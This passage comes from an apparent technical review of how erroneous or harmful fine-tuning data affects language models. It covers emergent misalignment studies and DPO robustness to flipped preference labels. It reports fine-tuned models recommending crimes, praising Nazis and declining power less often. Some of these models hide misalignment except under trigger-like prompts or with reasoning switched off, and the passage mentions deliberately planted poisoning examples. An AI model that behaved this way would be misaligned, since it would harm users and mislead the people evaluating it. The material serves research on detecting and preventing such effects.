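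Gains are smaller with the natural mistakes that language models make when they label data. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested a training method that gives less weight to particular kinds of suspected error. It improved models' accuracy at finding names in text by 0.8 to 2.0 points per dataset. The best settings depended on which mistakes the labelling model tended to make, and a developer needs a small set of correct labels to find that out.

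## Experiments that mix in wrong or harmful advice

In the replacement experiments, poor answers mostly made a model worse at the same kind of task, but wrong or harmful advice can do broader damage. After fine-tuning on only bad advice about car maintenance, a model may recommend crimes to someone who asks how to earn money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. Under the mixture argument, this spread should occur only if the model treats very different prompts as alike. Because the damage can spread, a developer can't judge what share of bad examples is tolerable by testing only the subject they came from.

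### How researchers produce and score emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, false answers to factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results, all in conversations unrelated to code.

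Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money fast, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to filter out.

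Most studies score the effect in the way Betley and colleagues did, which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe and build on:

1. The fine-tuned model answers a small set of open questions many times.
2. An LLM judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence.
3. Answers with a coherence score of 50 or less drop out, since a damaged model can write nonsense that looks sinister.
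4. The misalignment rate is the fraction of the remaining answers with an alignment score below 30.

If a model gives 800 answers, of which 700 are coherent, and 35 of the coherent answers score below 30, its rate is 5% (35 of 700). Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter definition, counting only answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

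Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the bad ones because imitating them makes such advice more likely. The model would then pick up their other habits too. This fits the earlier suggestion that errors spread when a general habit is simpler to learn than a list of topics.

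### The share at which misbehaviour appears

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. In both subjects, the toxic persona feature became more active from 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero, so the model had begun to change well before the test detected it. The researchers also warn that 25% isn't a lower bound.

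Ouyang, T and Jin ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), covering code, finance, health and law. They again used 6,000 training examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% had wrong answers. An LLM judge then rated each model's answers to about 100 new questions in the same subject as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or dangerous. The table gives the number of answers rated poor or dangerous after training on obviously wrong answers.

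| Wrong answers in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

Ouyang and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from these results. In their results section, they call the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant. In their conclusion, they write that 10% is enough for a dramatic drop in performance and safety, and that 10% to 25% can make both worse by an order of magnitude. The figures support the results section, since models trained on up to 25% incorrect data give about as many poor or dangerous answers as the original model.

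The number of excellent ratings did fall sharply even when only 10% of the training answers were obviously wrong. The original GPT-4o got 89 in finance, 92 in health and 78 in law, while the models trained on this mix got 16, 42 and 9. But the researchers never trained a model on correct answers only, and the point labelled "100% correct" in their graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning. The drop may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, for example if the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own. The finance ratings support this explanation, because the number of excellent answers stayed at 14 to 17 as the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 50%.

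Two of the three authors work at Invisible Technologies, a company that supplies AI training data, and the third gives a Berkeley address. The company has a commercial interest in the paper's call for extremely careful data curation, and the tables support a milder version of that call.

The steep rise between 50% and 75% roughly matches theory. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, where wrong answers should stay rare until most of the training examples are wrong. The measured change was more gradual, with about a tenth of the answers already bad at 50% and only about half at 75%.

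Harmful answers to questions outside the training subject appeared only at even higher shares of wrong training answers. At shares of 50% or less, the finance and law models gave none. At 75%, the rate of harmful answers was between 0% and 9.5%, depending on the subject and the type of error. At 90%, it was 22.5% for finance and 29.7% for law with obvious errors, and 38.9% and 46.5% with subtle ones. The code models gave no harmful answers at any share. The table for health repeats the finance figures, so the study has no usable alignment results for health, where Wang and colleagues had found an effect at 25%.

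### Harmful medical answers, with and without reasoning

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He compared each model with one trained only on the correct answers, a control that Ouyang and colleagues left out.

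His main test covered 30 situations, each worded six ways, in which a model could seek more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. He also asked medical questions that were not in the training set. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned models with this reasoning switched on and off. The middle columns show the percentage-point change in how often the model declined the extra power.

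| Harmful share in training | Declining power, reasoning on | Declining power, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | -4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | -0.9 | -15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | -1.2 | -30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | -8.7 | -36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | -12.1 | -42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model looked unaffected by harmful shares of up to 75%, including 1%, 5% and 7.5%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, also got worse. Its score fell by 18.6 points at 75% and 30.6 points at 100%.

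In the medical results without reasoning, harmful answers rose roughly in proportion to the amount of harmful data, as the mixture argument predicts. Half the harmful data produced about half as many harmful answers as the full amount (25% against 54%), and three quarters produced about three quarters as many. The true rates are probably higher, because the model used to label the answers labelled only 77% of the harmful ones as harmful in a check on the original data.

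The smallest effects are uncertain. With reasoning off, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more, so the 4.7-point fall at a 25% share may be chance. With reasoning on, it could detect changes of about 3 points, but an unchanged model's scores also varied by up to 3 points between servers. Kaplan can't rule out a small effect at low shares, and a test of a few dozen questions can't rule one out either.

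A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, for reasons that are only partly clear. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide roughly half as much, so the content of the reasoning can't explain the whole effect. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the final answers, which suggests that the model wasn't planning something harmful and then hiding it. Measurements of the model's internal activity, taken with reasoning off, rose steadily with the harmful share of the training data. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a developer who tests a model only in its default setting could miss a problem that some users will encounter.

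In this study, the original model refused 87% of harmful requests, and the version fine-tuned only on correct medical advice refused 79%. The test had only 35 requests, so the difference is within the noise, but it shows why an untuned model is a poor substitute, in comparisons, for one trained on clean data.

### Which bad examples, and in what data

Two datasets with the same share of bad answers may have very different effects, depending on which bad answers they contain. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), fine-tuning on one selection of 5% of a harmful dataset led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another 5% selection led to only 20%. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, so a developer can't simply reuse a list of the worst ones for a different model.

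The experiments so far used training sets on a single subject, but real instruction sets are broader. Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) took samples from two real sets, UltraChat and Dolci, and added enough bad examples to make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data. They then tested the fine-tuned models with multiple-choice questions about specific kinds of misbehaviour. When they added examples of sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong, to UltraChat, significant misbehaviour became only slightly more frequent as the share of bad examples increased. If the curve is really that flat, cutting the share from 50% to 10% would remove little of the harm, and a developer would have to get it well below 10% to see a benefit.

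Reading the data first doesn't seem to make misbehaviour much easier to predict either. Chen and colleagues showed language models a sample of each dataset and asked them which kinds of misbehaviour it would cause. On a balanced set of cases, where guessing gets 50% right, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%. A system trained for the task got 69.7%. It combined a closer reading of the data with facts about the model and about how common each problem was.

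They also used this system's predictions to help a classifier remove suspect examples from 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations. Models trained on the remaining conversations did better on the multiple-choice test than models trained on all 1,000, but in longer open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error. It is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the right examples. Training on a random half of the data gave the worst multiple-choice results on three of the four models, but results were mixed when the researchers compared their filter with deleting the same number of examples at random.

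### Models that resist, and stopping early

Fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't misalign every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two random seeds for each. They counted a model as affected if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected with both seeds. Three more were affected with one seed, and seven were affected with neither. GPT-4o, which they also tested, became misaligned, as it had in the original study.

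In the affected models, misalignment usually appeared late in training. The researchers saved copies during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that copy came after 8 of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples, when the model had learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide the intermediate copies, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

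This is less reassuring for a developer whose data contains bad answers by accident. The models kept the skill of writing insecure code, which such a developer doesn't want them to learn. The developer needs to know how much a model learns from the good answers before it picks up bad habits from the rest, and these experiments can't show that because their training sets had no good answers. A copy that showed no significant misalignment could also have a small amount that 720 test answers were too few to detect.

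Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical answers, and all 12 became misaligned on the main test, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. Early stopping didn't solve this, because no model could avoid misalignment and still keep 90% of its task performance. Part of the reason is that the test includes questions about harm and safety, which are close to what the models were learning. On a separate test of truthfulness, only 7 of the 12 models got worse, and early stopping prevented the decline in most of those 7.

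The researchers also found that larger models were more vulnerable. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice, though insecure code had consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters. But Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and found no clear relationship with size. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral-3 changed the most, Llama-3.3-70B changed about half as much, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all.

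The results for code are easy to reconcile, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had only 70 billion parameters. The medical results are harder to reconcile, and differences in model families and test questions may both contribute. Qwen3.8-27B is also not necessarily a safer model. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and in this model's unusual architecture those weights left many layers partly untouched. They also trained each combination only once, so some of the ranking could be due to chance.

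### How much the score depends on the test

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from scoring. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same answers with different judges and with slightly different rules for scores on the threshold. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Scoring, rather than the data, might therefore explain a difference of this size between two papers.

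The measured misalignment rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. The rate was 20% on those eight and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Domingues and colleagues compared the eight questions with a broader test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its score is

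$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The shift is the fraction of the possible increase that happened, so a rise from 40% to 70% scores 0.5. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced a rate of zero on the original questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Wrong mathematics also produced a rate of zero, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. Results on the original questions tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. However, those questions are more likely to miss a narrow change, which a dataset with a small share of bad answers may produce.

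Harmless training data can also raise the share of answers rated as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. The rate was 4.52% after training on crude but harmless answers about bodily waste. Neither set contains bad advice, so a rate of about 5% may show that odd training data has weakened the model's earlier safety training, not that the model has learned to be harmful.

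Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause misalignment, since correct advice left it near zero in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Domingues and colleagues. But correct advice is also much less unusual than insecure code or reckless medical advice. A control set that is equally unusual but harmless would help separate the effect of harmfulness from that of unusualness.

These problems affect comparisons between studies more than comparisons within one. Kaplan's experiment used the same questions and the same judge for models trained on 25%, 50% and 75% harmful answers, so a steady trend across those models is hard to attribute to the judge. The exact share of harmful answers at which the effect becomes visible is much less reliable, because a more sensitive test will detect the effect at a lower share.

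### Mixing in ordinary chat data

Harmful answers in a real training set usually come with a lot of ordinary data, which cancels them out on standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless chat answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, misalignment on the standard test questions was at most 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

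The misalignment came back when the prompt resembled the insecure code in the training data. The researchers asked the same questions but added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string (text formatted as code). With only 20% insecure code in the training set, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. At 90% insecure code, the rate was only slightly higher for GPT-4o, at 25.0%, but rose to 43.3% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained with as little as 5% insecure code.

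The same thing happened when the good and bad examples were much more alike. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set of recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other 80% were safe and contained no fish. It then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall, so a developer running the usual checks would have found nothing wrong.

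These results also help explain why Wang and colleagues found misalignment on ordinary questions in GPT-4o with 75% insecure code, whereas Dubiński and colleagues found almost none with 90%. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so nothing in a request indicated which kind of answer would follow. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat data, so every bad answer followed a programming request and every good one followed a conversational request. The model could therefore learn to behave badly only on programming requests. Gou and colleagues saw a similar separation when they left one type of task free of errors.

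Training on good data after the bad data works better, though it has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. They report this as 120 examples, although 35 times four is 140. Misalignment fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the misalignment came from training on code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still not quite back to their original level after 180 steps.

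Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 chat examples for the same purpose. GPT-4o then looked aligned on the ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, however, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. That is still low compared with the rates after mixing, so a repair is worth trying if a developer discovers harmful examples after training. The check afterwards should include prompts that resemble the bad data.

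Diluting the training data also changes a model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that after narrow fine-tuning, this activity reveals the training subject even when the model is processing unrelated text. Mixing in unrelated data mostly removed these traces, but in some cases the model also learned the intended material less well. Internal signs such as the toxic persona feature might therefore be harder to find in a model trained on a broad mixture than in the narrowly trained models where they were identified.

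Deliberately planted examples are a separate problem from accidental errors. Their effect can depend more on their number than on their share of the training set. Adding clean data does not always weaken them, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can make them more effective.

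## Experiments that vary errors in preference data

Researchers can easily add errors to preference data by swapping the labels on pairs of answers, so experiments can set the noise rate (the share of wrong labels) at any level. Most experiments use DPO, and its win rate usually falls by one to six points when 20% of the labels are flipped. At 40%, the drop ranges from about four points to more than twenty.

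### The DPO loss

DPO starts from an instruction-tuned model and keeps a frozen copy of it, called the reference model. For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the answer labelled better and $y_l$ the answer labelled worse. The loss on the pair is

$$L(y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,],\qquad s(y)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_0(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, which has weights $\theta$, and $p_0(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model. The difference between their logarithms, $s(y)$, measures how much training has raised or lowered the answer's probability. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Larger values of the constant $\beta$ keep the model closer to the reference.

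The margin $\Delta$ measures how far the model has moved towards the answer labelled as better. It starts at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, then with $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 0.14 and the loss is 0.63.

DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.05 for a margin $\Delta$ of 3 and 0.95 for a margin of −3. It therefore concentrates on pairs where the model disagrees with the label. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that this can amplify errors, since the model may disagree because the label is wrong.

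### How noisy real preferences are

*RE-PO* (2025) gives an example of a doubtful label from a widely used dataset. The prompt asks for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The answer labelled as better starts with the correct number, 13, but then adds a long series of problems and solutions, many of them wrong.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates. Crowd workers had rates of 19% to 37% on MT-Bench. Language models acting as raters had rates of 15% to 34% on MT-Bench, 22% on summaries of Reddit posts and about 41% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. Reward models had rates of 21% to 27% on the Reddit summaries and about 36% on Meta's data.

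These figures measure disagreement, which can overstate error. The lower figure for crowd workers matches the roughly 80% agreement between people that Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench. If two people each independently choose the worse answer 11% of the time, they disagree on about 20% of pairs, and if each does so 25% of the time, they disagree on about 38%. The true share of wrong labels in real datasets may therefore be much lower than the 20% to 40% that later papers often give.

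### A steep fall above 40% noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested noise rates from 5% to 50%. They needed to know which labels were wrong, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. One task was summarising Reddit posts, and the other was replying helpfully in a conversation. They introduced three kinds of error:

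- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise chooses an answer with probability $\sigma(d/\gamma)$, where $d$ is its lead in score over the other answer. Close pairs get wrong labels more often, and a larger $\gamma$ produces more errors overall.
- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each score before picking the higher one, like a reward model with imperfect judgement.

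After DPO training, the same reward model compared the new model's answers with those of the model before DPO, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement by this measure.

Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise but made the model worse at 50%, where the labels were random. Liang and colleagues quote the 30-point loss without mentioning that it occurs only at very high noise rates.

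The shape of the curve fits the theory. At noise rate $e$, the average signal in the labels is multiplied by $1-2e$, but a large dataset can average out much of the noise. As the noise rate rises from 40% to 50%, the remaining signal falls to zero.

The similar harm from all three kinds of error is more surprising, since a wrong label on a close pair should matter less. This may be partly because stochastic noise becomes almost random at high rates. To reach 45% noise on the summaries, the researchers set $\gamma$ to 8, which gives a pair one point apart in score the wrong label 47% of the time and a pair three points apart 41% of the time. At low rates, all the losses are small, so any difference between them is hard to detect.

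### Smaller losses in later experiments

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much gentler decline. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from either Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH) or UltraFeedback, a set of AI-rated answers to varied prompts. GPT-4o-mini then compared the model's answers with reference answers. The results are averages over ten seeds that varied only the generation of test answers, so they don't show how much separate training runs would differ.

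Liang and colleagues ran similar tests with two 7-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4 as the judge. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on HH. The table shows the win rates of ordinary DPO.

| Study and model | Data | No added noise | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | HH | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
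| Nishimori and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | UltraFeedback | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Liang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Liang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Reddit summaries | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Liang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Liang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Reddit summaries | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | HH | 54.4 | Not given | 49.0 |

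The choice of opponent explains part of the difference from the 2024 curve. Gao, Alon and Metzler measured improvement over the starting model, whereas a win rate against reference answers also includes whatever the model could do before DPO. If Llama-3.2-3B had, for example, already won 78% of its comparisons on HH, DPO on the original labels would have added 6.5 points. Flipping 40% of the labels would then have removed three quarters of that gain, even though the win rate fell by only 4.9 points.

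The results also depend on the judge. In the 2024 experiment, the same reward model supplied the correct labels and graded the result, so the correct labels matched the judge's criteria exactly. When GPT-4o-mini is the judge, even the original labels match its judgments only partly.

Existing errors also hide some of the damage from added ones. If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping a random 40% of all labels raises the total to 45%. The experiment then compares 25% noise with 45%, rather than 0% with 40%, so its starting score is already lower. But on the 2024 curve, scores would still drop a lot between 25% and 45%, so existing errors alone can't explain the small losses.

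Differences in the models and the amount of training probably also contribute. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was already a capable chat model, and a single pass over 20,000 pairs may not change it much. More training on noisy pairs can do more harm. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate on summaries was 56.8% after one epoch and 48.6% after three. Liang and colleagues also suggest that summarisation is more sensitive to noise than conversation because it is a more objective task.

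### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

If the noise rate is known, a developer can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Write $L^+$ for the DPO loss on a pair with the correct label and $L^-$ for the loss with the label reversed. The developer doesn't know which labels are correct, but can give weight $a$ to the loss with the label as it stands and weight $b$ to the loss with it reversed. A label is correct with probability $1-e$, so the average should satisfy

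$$(1-e)(aL^+ + bL^-) + e(aL^- + bL^+) = L^+$$

This holds when $(1-e)a+eb=1$ and $ea+(1-e)b=0$. Solving these equations gives the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w,y_l)-e\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

At a noise rate of 20%, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. At 40%, they are 3 and −2. Each pair then contributes two large terms of opposite sign, which makes the training signal noisier.

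The correction also adds $e/(1-2e)$ to the strength of the push on every pair, including wrongly labelled ones. This extra push never fades, so the model can always lower the loss on a wrongly labelled pair by moving further in the wrong direction. The method depends on having enough similar pairs with correct labels to outweigh the push from the wrong ones.

That condition held in the main test by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews. They removed close pairs, kept 10,000 for training and flipped 40% of the labels. The corrected loss achieved an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO achieved 0.88. The benefit was smaller or absent on more varied tasks. Nishimori and colleagues gave the corrected loss the true noise rate of 40%, and it scored 79.7% on HH and 55.2% on UltraFeedback, almost the same as ordinary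 DPO.

A simpler variant called conservative DPO adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which lowers the model's confidence in every label. It scored only 0.83 on the film reviews. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, it lowered Mistral-7B's win rate on UltraFeedback from 90.6% to 76.3% even without added noise.

### Losses that discount suspicious pairs

Other methods reduce the influence of pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which $\ell(\Delta)+\ell(-\Delta)$ is always the same constant $K$. With flipped labels, the average loss is

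$$(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta)+e\,\ell(-\Delta)=(1-2e)\,\ell(\Delta)+eK$$

Noise therefore scales and shifts the loss but doesn't change which model minimises it, as long as $e$ is below 50%. The developer doesn't need to know the noise rate. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, is one example of a symmetric loss. At a margin of −3, its gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.05, compared with 0.95 for DPO's loss. The drawback is that a symmetric loss can recover which answer is better but not by how much.

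ROPO, Liang and colleagues' method, combines the DPO loss with a more heavily weighted sigmoid loss. During training, it also replaces the 20% of pairs that have the highest loss with new pairs in which the model's own answer counts as the worse one.

By default, Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, weights each preference pair by the probability that the model currently gives to its label. If one pair's label has a probability of 90% and another's has 37%, the pairs' relative weights are about 1.42 and 0.58.

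Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the assumed noise rate. Apart from a constant, this is a loss that Chowdhury and colleagues had considered and rejected as biased. The two teams mean different things by bias. Chowdhury and colleagues wanted the average loss on noisy labels to equal the loss on clean ones, while Wang and colleagues wanted the best-fitting model to be the right one. They prove that their loss still works if the true noise rate is lower than the assumed one, which is useful because developers rarely know the rate. However, they assume that everyone would agree on the better answer if there were no noise.

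The table compares three of the newer methods with ordinary DPO and the corrected loss.

| Test | DPO, 40% flipped | Corrected loss, 40% flipped | New method, 40% flipped | New method, no added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid loss, HH | 79.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 85.8 |
| Sigmoid loss, UltraFeedback | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
| ROPO, Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 82.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 91.1 |
| ROPO, Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 49.6 | 52.6 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
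| Dr. DPO, HH | 49.0 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 56.7 |

The evidence for the sigmoid loss is the most straightforward because Nishimori and colleagues changed only the loss. The sigmoid loss recovered at least half of the performance DPO lost to noise, and it beat DPO by one to three points on the original labels.

ROPO's large lead on summaries is harder to interpret. It beat DPO by 16 points even without added noise, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the dataset already contained many errors. But ROPO also trains the model to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own, and the test compares the model's summaries with ones from the dataset. On UltraFeedback with 40% of preferences flipped, the new loss alone raised Mistral-7B's win rate by 3.7 points, filtering raised it by another 1.7, and adding the new pairs lowered it by 0.4. This contradicts the paper's description of filtering as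 the most effective part.

Dr. DPO's win rate was five points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none, which is hard to explain as an effect of noise. The model's accuracy at picking the better answer in test pairs fell, as expected, from 66.2% to 58.8%, so the win rates are probably less reliable than the accuracy figures. But accuracy can't replace win rates, because a model can get better at ranking close pairs while its own answers get worse, as *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* shows.

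### Regularisation and confidence filtering

Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried two standard forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. Raising $\beta$ generally didn't reduce the harm from noise, and sometimes made the results worse. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered performance significantly at higher rates. This is probably because both methods limit learning from correct labels as well as incorrect ones.

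Wu and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ worked better when they trained the starting model on poorer answers, because it let DPO move further from a bad starting point. But lowering $\beta$ didn't repair the damage from flipped labels.

Confidence filtering worked better. Gao, Alon and Metzler converted the difference between two answers' scores into a probability and dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 80% removed more than half of the pairs but consistently improved performance under stochastic and Gaussian noise. Most of these errors occur in pairs with similar scores, so removing them lowers the noise rate. A threshold of 99% left too little data and lowered performance.

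Filtering didn't help with random flips. The filter seems to have used only the size of the score difference, not whether it agreed with the label, so the remaining pairs had the same noise rate as before. The researchers took the scores from the same reward model that determined the correct labels. A developer who had that model could use it to correct the labels, and one with a less accurate model would probably see a smaller improvement from filtering.

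### Pairs that are too hard for the model

A correct label may also do harm if the model can't learn the distinction behind it. To test this, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked preference pairs by difficulty in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times with different splits and averaged the losses for each pair, counting pairs with a high average loss as difficult.

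Researchers found that four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained on only the easier pairs. They kept the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback and the easiest 60% of a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs. Random order worked about as well as sorting the easy pairs by difficulty, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised win rates by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. The researchers chose the 50% share after looking at results on the same test prompts, which probably favours that share somewhat.

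The best share of pairs to keep depended on the size of the model. On the smaller dataset, it rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Gao, Li and colleagues conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs. If so, a developer who trains a larger model with the share that works for a small one will discard useful data.

They also argue that wrong labels aren't the main problem, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. But flipping helps only if most of the flipped labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would make 70% wrong. The result therefore rules out wrong labels in most of the hard pairs, but a substantial minority could still be mislabelled. Hard pairs also did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than in the cleaner dataset.

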